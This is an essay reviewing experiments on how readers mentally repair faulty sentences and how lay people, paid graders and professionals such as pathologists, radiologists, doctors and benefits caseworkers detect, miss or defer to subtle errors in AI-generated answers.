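If repair depends on how much noise people expect, it should also depend on who is speaking. Gibson (2016), in a talk also called *Language processing over a noisy channel*, describes an experiment in which the same speakers recorded implausible sentences with and without a foreign accent. Listeners were more inclined to infer the plausible meaning when they heard the accent, presumably because they expected more slips from someone speaking a second language. Gibson puts the effect at about 20% for sentences like the one about the candle and about 15% for sentences such as "The businessman benefited the tax law". The accent made no reliable difference for sentences like "The ball kicked the girl", which need two changes.

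By the same reasoning, people may be less willing to repair a sentence if they think an AI wrote it. Readers who know that language models rarely drop words have less reason to suspect a missing "to". Models are also known for making false statements, which gives readers more reason to take a strange sentence literally. Testing this would require showing people faulty sentences labeled as written by an AI or a human and asking what the sentences meant. Several recent experiments have instead measured brain activity while people read text under the two labels.

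### The N400 and the P600

Electrodes on the scalp can record small changes in voltage as someone reads. Researchers average the recordings from many words of the same kind to find the response that typically follows such a word. The N400, one of the two responses that matter most for language, is a negative wave that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. It is larger when the word's meaning does not fit, as in "He spread his warm bread with socks", an example from *A time and place for language comprehension*. It roughly reflects surprise at a word's meaning, or difficulty in retrieving that meaning or fitting it into the sentence.

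The P600 is a positive wave that is strongest from about 600 milliseconds. Grammatical errors such as "Every Monday he mow the lawn" often produce it, and so do misspellings such as "fone". Researchers disagree about its cause. Some think it reflects reanalysis of the sentence, while others attribute it to integrating the word with the rest of the meaning, or to general monitoring for errors.

Ryskin, Stearns and colleagues (2020), in *The P600 ERP component as an index of rational error correction*, suggest that the P600 may be a sign of repair. They analysed recordings from 24 people who read sentences such as "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing anecdote". Some versions ended with "anecdotes", "hearse" or "antidote". A hearse has nothing to do with amusing stories, whereas "antidote" is only a few letters from the right word. The table shows the difference in voltage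 from the correct word, in microvolts (millionths of a volt).

| Last word | Difference at 300–500 ms (N400) | Difference at 600–800 ms (P600) |
|---|---|---|
| "hearse" | −4.09 | −0.85 (not reliable) |
| "anecdotes" | −0.48 (not reliable) | +2.10 |
| "antidote" | −1.37 | +1.34 |

"Antidote" produced a much smaller N400 than "hearse", and it also produced a P600, which "hearse" did not. Ryskin and colleagues propose that the P600 grows with the odds that the writer meant the expected sentence rather than the one on the page. In the worked example, these odds were 2 to 1 for the candle and 0.004 to 1 for the ball.

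Later evidence for this proposal is mixed. Li, Ortega and colleagues, in *Adaptation to noisy language input in real time*, tested 48 people on adapted versions of the same sentences. Half of them also read 40 sentences with obvious typing errors, such as "firetan" for "fireman". The N400 was again smaller for wrong words that were closer to the right one. But there was no reliable P600 for near misses, or even for grammatical errors. In the main analysis, the extra typing errors made no reliable difference to either response. If grammatical errors can fail to produce a P600, the absence of a P600 doesn't show that a reader made no repair.

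A small N400 can also have more than one explanation. *Tracking Lexical and Semantic Prediction Error Underlying the N400* discusses an experiment in which a wrong word that suited the scene (for instance, someone opening the menu in a restaurant) produced a small N400 and a large P600. Readers may have briefly thought the sentence made sense, then noticed the problem and revised their interpretation. Or the scene may have already brought related words to mind, so the wrong word was easy to retrieve.

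### Nonsense under an AI label

*Comprehending semantic and syntactic anomalies from an LLM versus human interlocutor* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2024) gave the first results of two experiments on Mandarin Chinese sentences, and *Comprehending semantic and syntactic anomalies in text attributed to an LLM* reports them in full. The first experiment used errors of meaning, such as "moon" in place of "clock" in a sentence about Xiaoling setting the clock and going to bed. The researchers told half the participants that a language model had written the sentences, and had them chat with OpenAI's GPT-4 for about three minutes first. They told the other half that people had written them. Both groups read the same sentences and judged whether each one made sense.

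The second experiment, with different participants, used grammatical errors. A typical sentence combined "tomorrow" with a marker of past experience, roughly as in "Tomorrow, Xiaoming ate a hamburger". The analyses covered 58 people in the first experiment and 56 in the second. The table gives the average voltage difference, in microvolts, between faulty and correct sentences.

| Error | Response | AI label | Human label |
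|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | N400 | −0.57 | −1.13 |
| Meaning | P600 | 1.75 | 0.94 |
| Grammar | P600 | 0.87 | 0.04 (not reliable) |

Nonsense produced an N400 about half as large under the AI label as under the human label, followed by a P600 nearly twice as large. Rao and colleagues argue that people expect language models to get facts wrong but not grammar. Participants' beliefs partly fit this explanation. Among those who thought an AI had written the sentences, people who rated language models' knowledge as more humanlike had a larger N400 and a smaller P600 to errors of meaning, closer to the responses under the human label. The ratings did not reliably predict responses to grammatical errors. However, participants gave the ratings after the experiment, so reading the nonsense may have influenced their view of AI instead of the other way round.

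The grammar result is weaker, because the difference between the two labels was only marginally significant. It arose partly because errors under the human label produced almost no P600, although earlier studies had found one for the same kind of error. Participants may have made allowances for human slips, as Rao and colleagues suggest, or the experiment may have missed the response.

A Czech experiment suggests the same about errors of meaning. Chládková, Svoboda and Filip (2026), in *Who Wrote the Story?*, had 38 people read two stories resembling fairy tales, one under an AI label and one under a human label. People had written both. A quarter of the sentences ended with a word that did not fit, and these words produced a smaller N400 under the AI label. Because each participant read under both labels, differences between groups of readers cannot explain the result. The conference abstract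 gives no P600 result.

A Spanish experiment did not find this pattern with false facts. In *Does the brain similarly process information from an AI vs. a human*, Filimonova, Cowan and colleagues (2026) showed 29 people true, unfamiliar and false statements, such as that a dog's tongue is black. An icon before each statement indicated an AI or human source. False statements produced a larger N400 than true ones and a larger P600 than unfamiliar ones, but neither effect depended on the source. The source also did not affect how true people thought the statements were. The results are preliminary, the group was small, and an icon that changes from one sentence to the next may create weaker expectations than a chat with GPT-4. But a plain false statement is more like a typical chatbot error than "set the moon" is.

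### Expecting an error is not forgiving it

Rao and colleagues describe readers as more tolerant of an AI's errors of meaning, but their brain recordings also fit other explanations. A smaller N400 may mean that people expected errors from an AI, so nonsense surprised them less. That expectation could make them read more carefully. Chládková and colleagues suggest instead that people make weaker predictions about the next word when they think an AI wrote the text, which might make a wrong word easier to overlook.

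The larger P600 is also ambiguous. It may mean that people worked harder to make sense of a sentence they attributed to an AI. If Ryskin and colleagues are right about the P600, it might mean more repair, although "moon" and "clock" are not similar words in Chinese, so a slip of the pen is an unlikely explanation for the error. The task may have contributed too, because, as Ryskin and colleagues point out, errors of meaning usually produce a P600 only when people have to judge the sentences, as Rao's participants did. But both groups had the same task, so this would not by itself explain the difference between the labels.

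Neither response measures whether people forgave an error. To find that out, researchers would have to ask how serious people thought it was, but Rao and colleagues asked only whether the sentences made sense. They also excluded the roughly 4% of trials in the first experiment on which participants answered incorrectly, so their results come from nonsense that people had correctly rejected under both labels. The errors were also crude. Few people would miss that someone had set the moon, so a reduced response to that sentence is weak evidence about whether an AI label makes readers more likely to miss a slightly wrong dose or date.

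Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, studied real AI errors. They took 60 pictures that a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, had described with some mistakes, such as miscounted objects. For each picture, they chose one wrong and one correct sentence from the model's description. The 27 participants looked at a picture for six seconds, read a sentence about it one word at a time and judged whether the two matched. They were right 84% of the time.

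The wrong words that people caught produced stronger responses at about 100 and 200 milliseconds than the wrong words they missed. Researchers associate such early responses with attention. This suggests that people often overlooked the errors they accepted, since noticing an error and excusing it would probably have produced more of the early response. The evidence is thin because each person missed only about seven wrong sentences. People also had little reason to excuse an error, since they only had to say whether the sentence matched the picture. The study included no human-written text for comparison.

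## Do people believe slightly wrong AI answers more than plainly wrong ones?

Comparing slight errors with plain ones requires answers to the same question that differ in how wrong they are. For *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), Nahar, Seo and colleagues took 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write three short answers to each: one genuine, one with subtle fabrications and one with substantial fabrications.

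One question was what colour the sun is when viewed from space. The genuine answer was white, the slightly wrong one was a "pale violet hue", and the heavily wrong one was a brilliant neon green. Another was how Napoleon's height compared with that of other men of his time. The genuine answer gave his height as 5 feet 6.5 inches, the slightly wrong one as 5 feet 4, and the heavily wrong one as 7 feet 2.

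In January 2024, 419 people in the United States each read 18 answers, six of each kind, and saw only one version of any answer. They could like, dislike or share each answer, and then rated its accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), with 3 meaning "unsure". About half saw a warning that the answer might contain inaccurate information beside every answer. The table combines the two groups.

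| | Genuine | Slightly wrong | Heavily wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy rating | 3.99 | 3.21 | 2.43 |
| Rated inaccurate (1 or 2) | 8.3% | 28.6% | 52.9% |
| Rated unsure (3) | 19.4% | 23.6% | 22.1% |
| Rated accurate (4 or 5) | 72.3% | 47.9% | 25.0% |
| Liked | 71.1% | 52.1% | 34.2% |
| Disliked | 10.4% | 27.8% | 47.9% |
| Shared | 15.1% | 12.3% | 11.4% |

People rated nearly half of the slightly wrong answers as accurate, compared with a quarter of the heavily wrong ones. The effect was large (partial eta squared = 0.59), meaning that the degree of error accounted for 59% of the variation in ratings that the other factors in the analysis left unexplained. Partial eta squared was 0.44 for likes, 0.46 for dislikes and only 0.02 for sharing. People shared slightly and heavily wrong answers about equally often.

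Without the warning, people could tell slightly wrong answers from genuine ones to some extent. They called only 8% of the genuine answers inaccurate, but more than three times that share of the slightly wrong ones. Nahar and colleagues describe detection of both kinds of fabrication as near or below chance, because someone clicking at random would choose one of the two "inaccurate" ratings 40% of the time. That is a poor baseline, since people did not click at random.

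### What the warning changed

If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as a flag, the averages for each group give a rough value for sensitivity, d′.

| Group | Genuine flagged | Slightly wrong flagged | Heavily wrong flagged | d′, slight | d′, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 8.6% | 25.3% | 48.4% | 0.70 | 1.32 |
| Warning | 8.0% | 31.8% | 57.4% | 0.93 | 1.59 |

With the warning, people flagged more of the fabrications but no more of the genuine answers, which looks like a real but small gain in sensitivity. The average rating fell from 3.29 to 3.13 for slight fabrications (partial eta squared = 0.012) and from 2.56 to 2.30 for heavy ones (0.022). Dislikes rose from 25% to 30% for slight fabrications and from 44% to 52% for heavy ones, while likes and shares did not reliably change. Even with the warning, people rated about 46% of the slight fabrications as accurate.

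Two thirds of the answers in this experiment were wrong, so the warning applied more often than it would to a good chatbot's answers. Where errors are rare, the same warning might have less effect, or might mostly make people doubt correct answers.

### With search results to hand

A second experiment let some participants check the answers. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, had GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 write answers, then showed nine to each of 560 people. One group saw only the questions and answers. A second also saw the top three Google results for each question. A third got a search bar with a query already typed in, ran the search and uploaded a screenshot of the results. Everyone rated each answer's accuracy and their own confidence in that rating, both out of 5. The table gives the average accuracy rating, with confidence in brackets.

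| Group | Genuine | Slightly wrong | Heavily wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 (3.91) | 3.66 (3.53) | 3.01 (3.74) |
| Results supplied | 3.99 (4.09) | 3.37 (3.57) | 2.65 (3.68) |
| Own search | 4.16 (4.32) | 3.42 (3.73) | 2.63 (3.90) |

Without search results, people rated slight fabrications only 0.32 points below genuine answers, a little under half a standard deviation. The gap grew to 0.62 points when people were given search results and 0.74 when they searched for themselves. Either way, search results lowered the ratings of both slight and heavy fabrications by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, and neither method was reliably more effective. Only people who searched for themselves also rated genuine answers higher than people without search results did.

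The search results contained at least one correct answer about 91% of the time, yet the slightly wrong answers averaged about 3.4, above the middle of the scale. Some people may not have read the results closely. Others may have found results that answered the question but didn't cover the detail the model had altered, or may have seen the discrepancy and thought the answer good enough. The experiment did not record which of these happened. The third group's search also wasn't very independent, since 97% of the queries were unchanged from what the researchers had typed and about a third of the uploaded images were unusable. The experiment tested what happens when people run a ready-made search, which is a smaller step than deciding to check.

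In every group, people were least confident in their ratings of the slightly wrong answers, which suggests that slight errors left them uneasy. People who scored high on need for cognition, the enjoyment of analytical thinking, gave heavy fabrications lower ratings than other people did, but not slight ones. They were also more confident in all their ratings.

Participants also rated slight fabrications higher here than in the 2024 experiment (3.66 against 3.29, without a warning or search results), while genuine answers were rated 3.98 in both. This may be because newer models write more convincing fabrications. But the participants were different people, and the researchers had also changed their instructions to the models, now asking for slight fabrications that altered "minor but important" information.

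### Fooled, or marking fairly?

Rating a slightly wrong answer higher than a plainly wrong one may be sound judgement. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, and an answer with one wrong detail among several right ones is more accurate than one that is wrong throughout. Someone who knew Napoleon's exact height might reasonably call 5 feet 4 "somewhat accurate". The 2024 experiment counted that rating as a failure to detect the fabrication. A rating of 4 out of 5 could come from a reader who missed the error, mentally corrected it, or noticed it and excused it.

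A low rating is ambiguous too, because nobody had to identify the error. The answer about the neon green sun also called the colour a "closely guarded secret of space agencies worldwide", a claim readers might distrust whatever the colour. Such differences were likely because the model's instructions called for subtle changes in the slight fabrications and "substantial and noticeable" ones in the heavy fabrications. The fact that people noticed the heavy ones more often therefore partly confirms that the model followed its instructions.

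Some of the slight fabrications contained several errors. The one about Napoleon gave the wrong height, called him "notably shorter" than the average man and linked his nickname, the Little Corporal, to his stature. These errors fit the popular belief that he was short, whereas the heavy version opened by contradicting that belief. People may have accepted the slight version because they had heard it before, not because it was close to the truth. The questions came from a benchmark of misconceptions, so the same could have happened with other questions.

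Neither experiment established what participants already knew, so unlike the Moses experiments, they cannot separate people who overlooked an error from people who had never known the fact. In the 2024 experiment, the researchers deliberately did not ask about prior knowledge, because asking would have made everyone think harder about accuracy and diluted the effect of the warning. When participants explained afterwards why they had judged an answer to be fabricated, 71% mentioned claims they could not verify, 58% logical errors and 58% a lack of common sense. These are mostly judgements of plausibility, and a slightly wrong answer is likely to seem plausible.

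A fairer test would vary how far one detail is from the truth while keeping the rest of the answer the same. It would also require people to mark the error.

### Asking whether there is an error

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, came closer to that by asking 800 people whether an AI system's reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Each participant saw a picture, a description of a situation, the system's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and its reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, but in other cases the researchers had removed a necessary step, introduced a contradiction or added an invented detail.

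They said yes to 15.5% of the sound explanations, 39.4% of those with a missing step, 66.3% of those with an invented detail and 69.0% of those with a contradiction. These averages give a d′ of about 0.75 for missing steps, 1.44 for invented details and 1.51 for contradictions. Missing steps were the hardest to detect, perhaps because an explanation can omit a step without saying anything false, whereas a contradiction leaves two sentences that clash.

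Park and colleagues suggest that readers may have supplied the missing step themselves, thinking it too obvious to state. That would be repair, but it might also be a correct reading, since ordinary explanations leave out a great deal. Some participants may have disagreed with the researchers about what counts as an error. Responses to missing steps are therefore only a rough guide to how people treat a wrong date or dose.

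People who saw a flaw but thought it unimportant could still answer yes to the direct question, so most of those who answered no had probably overlooked the flaw or mentally repaired it. Their other answers fit this. On scales of 1 to 7, people who missed an error averaged 4.08 for agreement with the verdict and 3.12 for trust in the system, close to the averages of 4.21 and 3.23 after a sound explanation. Those who flagged an error averaged 3.30 and 1.99. However, people were not randomly assigned to these two groups, and those who already agreed with a verdict may have examined the reasoning less.

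### What paid graders punish

Companies and researchers pay people to compare AI answers, and use the results to rank and train models. These graders have to weigh a factual slip against the answer's other qualities, such as grammar, length and tone.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, used 40 general questions to test how people judge answers with minor and major errors. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of each answer, some with factual errors, some with the mistakes of a person learning English and some only half as long. They then edited the versions by hand where needed. For a question about coping with stress, the version with minor errors recommended sleeping for ten hours and meditating with a professional "like John Zen". The version with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

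Graders saw two versions side by side and chose the better one or declared a tie. The researchers turned these verdicts into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. A version gains points when it wins and loses them when it is beaten, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often A will beat B, with a tie counting as half a win:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

The 377 crowdworkers made 5,280 comparisons. The "experts" were 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. They made 200 comparisons. Of the shortened versions, the table includes only the correct one.

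| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct facts, spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 |
| Correct facts, grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct but half as long | 970 | 1029 |

By the formula, crowdworkers would prefer a correct answer to one with several major errors only 59% of the time, and experts would do so 83% of the time. When the wrong answer has just one minor error, the figures are 52% and 54%, so that error made almost no difference to either group's preferences.

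The crowdworkers ranked even answers like the flute yoga one slightly above correct answers with bad grammar, and well above correct answers that were short. Wu and Aji present this preference for false answers over clumsy or brief ones as their main result, but the experts only partly shared it. The experts ranked answers with one minor error about level with those with spelling mistakes, and slightly above those with bad grammar. Several minor errors lowered an answer's ranking much more than bad grammar did, and about as much as being half the length.

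Another round of grading may help explain why a single minor error lowered ratings so little. When the experts judged accuracy alone, they rated the correct version 1180 and the version with one minor error 1090, a gap of 90 points, compared with 25 when they judged the answer as a whole. If the difference is real, the experts could see the error when they looked for it but excused it in their overall judgment. But there were so few expert comparisons that chance could account for much of the difference. The crowdworkers showed no such pattern. Even for accuracy, they rated the version with several minor errors (1036) slightly above the version with one (1026).

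A factual error also lowers an answer's score only slightly when graders give a single overall score. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers score answers from 1 to 5 and another mark ten kinds of error in the same answers. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The link between factual errors and scores may be weak partly because the workers marking errors missed many of the factual ones.

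### Confidence and hesitation

The same researchers then varied the tone by telling language models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers again looked for factual errors and were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers also marked a sample themselves.

| Tone | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
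|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Unaltered | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. Individual graders missed fewer errors than the gap suggests, because Hosking and colleagues kept only the majority verdict on each answer, which left out any error that only one of four people noticed. But they did this for every tone, so it does not explain why the crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers.

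Cautious answers received the lowest scores for overall quality, even though they contained the fewest factual errors. They also tended to be shorter, which graders dislike, so hesitant wording may not fully explain the low scores. Across all the answers, those that seemed more assertive scored higher for quality (correlation 0.68).

An overall impression can also affect how people judge individual facts. To check that graders were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that belonged to a different question. Graders correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, even though their instructions were to judge the facts independently of the request. If a bad impression makes people suspect factual errors, a good one may well make them less suspicious, and a small error usually appears in an answer that makes a good impression.

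Park and colleagues found a similar effect of tone in their experiment on moral reasoning, where they reworded explanations with phrases such as "without doubt" or "perhaps". People reported an error in 40.5% of confident explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 50.4% of hedged ones, while their agreement and trust hardly changed. These percentages appear to include sound explanations, since people reported errors in about 58% of the three flawed kinds on average. Confident wording may therefore have reduced false alarms as well as correct detections, making people less likely to report errors but not necessarily worse at telling flawed explanations from sound ones.

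### Graders who fill in the gaps

It is hard to tell what graders were thinking from scores and error counts alone. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) also looked at written comments. Three evaluators judged answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat in three rounds of 10, 7 and 6 prompts. Two analysts then compared the evaluators' scores and comments with the answers.

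The researchers conclude that fluent, well-organised answers made evaluators more likely to "repair and fill in the gaps", resolve contradictions and treat speculation as reasonable elaboration. One prompt asked about changes introduced by a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, but then listed changes anyway. None of the evaluators reported this. In another case, the user wanted to see cherry blossom in Japan but could travel only in mid-May. Le Chat recommended blossom festivals held at other times and mentioned only at the end that most of the blossom would be over. Evaluators seldom objected to such misplaced information, and often treated extra detail as a merit.

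The evaluators also tended to like long answers with many citations, even when the sources were weak or missing. When Gemini used 1,551 words on a question about bus passengers' rights that Le Chat answered in 386, the analysts found that the longer answer gave no better information.

This is weak evidence for repair. The evaluators and analysts all belonged to one six-person research team at a Portuguese university, and the evaluators knew the purpose of the study. They graded no matching set of sound answers for comparison. In the first round, the team had to drop the citation assessment because someone pasted the citations incorrectly. The evaluators were also tired and reported a heavy mental load. The main weakness is that the repair is the analysts' interpretation of comments and silences. An evaluator who wrote nothing about the missing charter may have reconciled Gemini's two statements,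 or may not have noticed the conflict.

Some of the written remarks are easier to interpret. In the first round, evaluators sometimes criticised an answer but still gave it a good score, so they had not overlooked what they complained about. But not all of these complaints were about errors. One evaluator marked a complete and clear answer as insufficiently justified because it was too brief.

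## Do professionals catch plausible AI mistakes in their own field?

Most of the people who rated fabricated chatbot answers for Nahar and colleagues had no special knowledge of the subject. Doctors and benefits advisers should be better at catching wrong answers in their own fields, because they often know enough to recognise them. Several recent experiments gave such professionals wrong AI advice and counted how often they accepted it. The researchers did not compare subtle errors with obvious ones, so their results show how much professionals overrely on AI in general, but not whether subtle errors are especially hard for them to catch.

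### From the cockpit to the clinic

The study of automation bias began in aviation. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, *Stuck on Suggestions*, 2026). Skitka and her co-workers divided it into errors of commission, such as shutting down a healthy engine after a false fire warning, and errors of omission, such as missing a real fire because no warning sounded.

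In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey linked automation bias to complacency, the poor monitoring of an automated system, and explained both in terms of attention. A later review found that people made more of these errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied (cited in Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*).

In a 2012 review of the medical evidence, Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt proposed counting "negative consultations", in which a clinician first reaches the right answer alone and then abandons it for a system's wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues report a range of 6% to 11% in the studies they reviewed. This measure is as strong as the one in the stricter Moses experiments, because the clinician demonstrably had the right answer.

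A clinician may also notice that the AI's answer differs from their own, think it over and wrongly conclude that the AI is right, a possibility that trivia questions seldom raise. This counts as overlooking the error, since the clinician never recognizes the output as wrong, but the cause is deference rather than inattention.

### Experts who give up a right answer

Rosbach and colleagues counted negative consultations among 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. This estimate matters because genetic tests need a minimum share of tumour DNA to give reliable results. Each expert judged 20 images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. The system was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial mistakes on the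 rest, none of them planted by the researchers.

Direct DNA sequencing requires a share of at least 25%, so an estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to a wrong answer. In another 29, the AI led an expert from a wrong answer to a right one. The system still cut the experts' typical error from about 14 percentage points to 12.

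The 7% understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. But some experts would have crossed the 25% line on a second look without any advice, and the experiment cannot show how many because no group repeated the task without the AI.

Rosbach and colleagues did not grade the AI's errors by plausibility, and small and large errors count the same under the 25% cutoff. If the true figure is 26%, an estimate of 24% is scored as wrong, just as 5% would be.

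The experts usually compromised between their own view and the AI's. A statistical model that treats the final estimate as a weighted mixture of the two gave the expert's first estimate a weight of 0.55 and the AI's a weight of 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its estimate was closer to the truth than the expert's, and 0.30 when it was further away. Some of this difference may reflect an ability to recognise bad advice, but some would appear even if the experts had ignored the AI, because a second estimate that happens to be more accurate will also lie closer to an accurate AI estimate.

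Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. Experts abandoned a correct answer no more often with the countdown than without it, but when they did, their average error was larger, at 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4. Each average comes from only 19 cases.

An AI can also make the same mistake as the expert. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier pathology experiment by Rosbach's group in which an AI estimate reinforced an expert's wrong estimate by matching it. A count of negative consultations leaves out such cases because the expert was already wrong.

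Wrong advice did much more damage in a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

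| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures are not comparable with the pathologists' 7%, which is a share of all assessments, including those without wrong advice. They still show that many specialists followed a wrong suggestion about an image they could examine themselves. A wrong BI-RADS category can be one or several steps from the right one, and the review does not break down the results by distance.

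### Doctors reading AI-written advice

The pathologists and radiologists received a number or a category, whereas a doctor who consults a chatbot gets an argument in fluent prose. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, confident wording could plausibly make automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of written advice. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

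According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the evidence for and against each one, and for sensible next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which recommendations each doctor had received.

| Average score | Sound recommendations | Errors in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
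| First-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14.0 and 18.3 points. These averages understate the effect of the flawed advice because they include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the doctors with flawed advice scored about 62% for their first-choice diagnosis on the remaining cases. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors in the flawed-advice group may never have seen the errors.

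NEJM Clinician describes the inserted errors as clinically significant but doesn't address how plausible they looked. Qazi and colleagues compared the flawed advice only with sound advice, not with cruder mistakes. Every group used AI, so the trial cannot show whether the doctors did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none.

Doctors also use AI to draft replies to patients, which they can edit before sending. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues tested primary-care doctors on such drafts, some of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to the PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* Medical Economics reports that doctors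 still welcomed the technology as a time-saver.

Every sentence in a draft with a harmful omission may be true. To catch the omission, the doctor has to think of what should be there, as Park and colleagues' participants had to do when an explanation lacked a step. In older research, an error of omission meant failing to notice something in the world that the system had not flagged. A doctor who checks only what a drafted reply says can make the same kind of mistake.

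"Missed" here means the doctors did not revise the draft to address the error, so some may have noticed it but excused it or corrected it mentally. Neither the PcMED Project nor Medical Economics breaks the errors down by plausibility, so the missed ones may include both subtle and glaring errors.

### Plausible wrong answers about food benefits

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for plausible errors. They recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for many kinds of support, including SNAP, the US programme once known as food stamps. The caseworkers answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up.

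A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each one. Depending on the group, 53% to 100% of the suggestions were correct. All were real outputs from GPT-4o or a smaller version of it. When a model had given more than one wrong answer to a question, the researchers and specialists in auditing benefit decisions chose the most plausible one.

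Plausible errors are easy to make in this subject because an answer that is right for one client can be wrong for another. For example, a client aged 60 or over can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, but a younger adult without a disability cannot.

The table gives the percentage of answers that the caseworkers got right on the 35 questions for which the researchers had a wrong suggestion to show.

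| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

Wrong suggestions did the most harm on the questions that caseworkers could best answer alone. Only four questions were easy, and Gosciak and colleagues classed them that way because the control group had done well on them, so luck may have inflated the 75%. Accuracy also fell sharply on the 11 medium questions. On the hard ones, caseworkers with a wrong suggestion did worse than guessing, which would give 20% to 25%.

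Wrong suggestions influenced the caseworkers almost as much as right ones. Across the 35 questions, wrong suggestions cut the share of correct answers by about half, from 38% to 18.5%. Correct suggestions cut the share of wrong answers by slightly more than half, from 62% to 27%. These are differences between groups, not individual changes of mind, but they suggest that the caseworkers had little ability to tell good suggestions from bad. How accurate they thought the chatbot was also had almost no correlation (0.04) with how accurate it had been for them.

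Caseworkers who chose the wrong answer had probably missed the chatbot's error or trusted the chatbot over their own judgment. Leniency toward the chatbot is an unlikely explanation, because a caseworker who thought the error minor, or who understood what the chatbot should have said, could still have chosen the right answer. Some may not have been trying, since about 37% failed a demanding attention check, although they were not reliably less accurate than the rest.

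Caseworkers don't appear to have spent extra time checking the chatbot's suggestions. Their median time per question was about 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without, though these figures combine right and wrong suggestions. Reading a suggestion takes time, so caseworkers who saw one may have spent less time thinking about the question itself.

This experiment comes closest to testing whether professionals catch small, plausible errors, but it included no implausible ones for comparison. Implausible suggestions might have misled fewer caseworkers, or those who did not know the rule might have followed them too.

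### Rejecting correct advice

Professionals also reject correct AI advice. Even when the chatbot was 96% to 100% accurate, the caseworkers averaged only 76%. On hard questions, a chatbot that was always right brought their accuracy to just 65%. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau" and consider it, if chatbots keep improving, a much larger problem than people accepting wrong suggestions. They attribute it to a lack of trust but did not test this directly.

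Caseworkers also did better with imperfect advice than with none, because the gains from correct suggestions outweighed the harm from wrong ones. With chatbots that were right 53% to 73% of the time, they averaged 57% accuracy, compared with 49% for the control group. With chatbots that were right 80% to 93% of the time, they averaged 73%.

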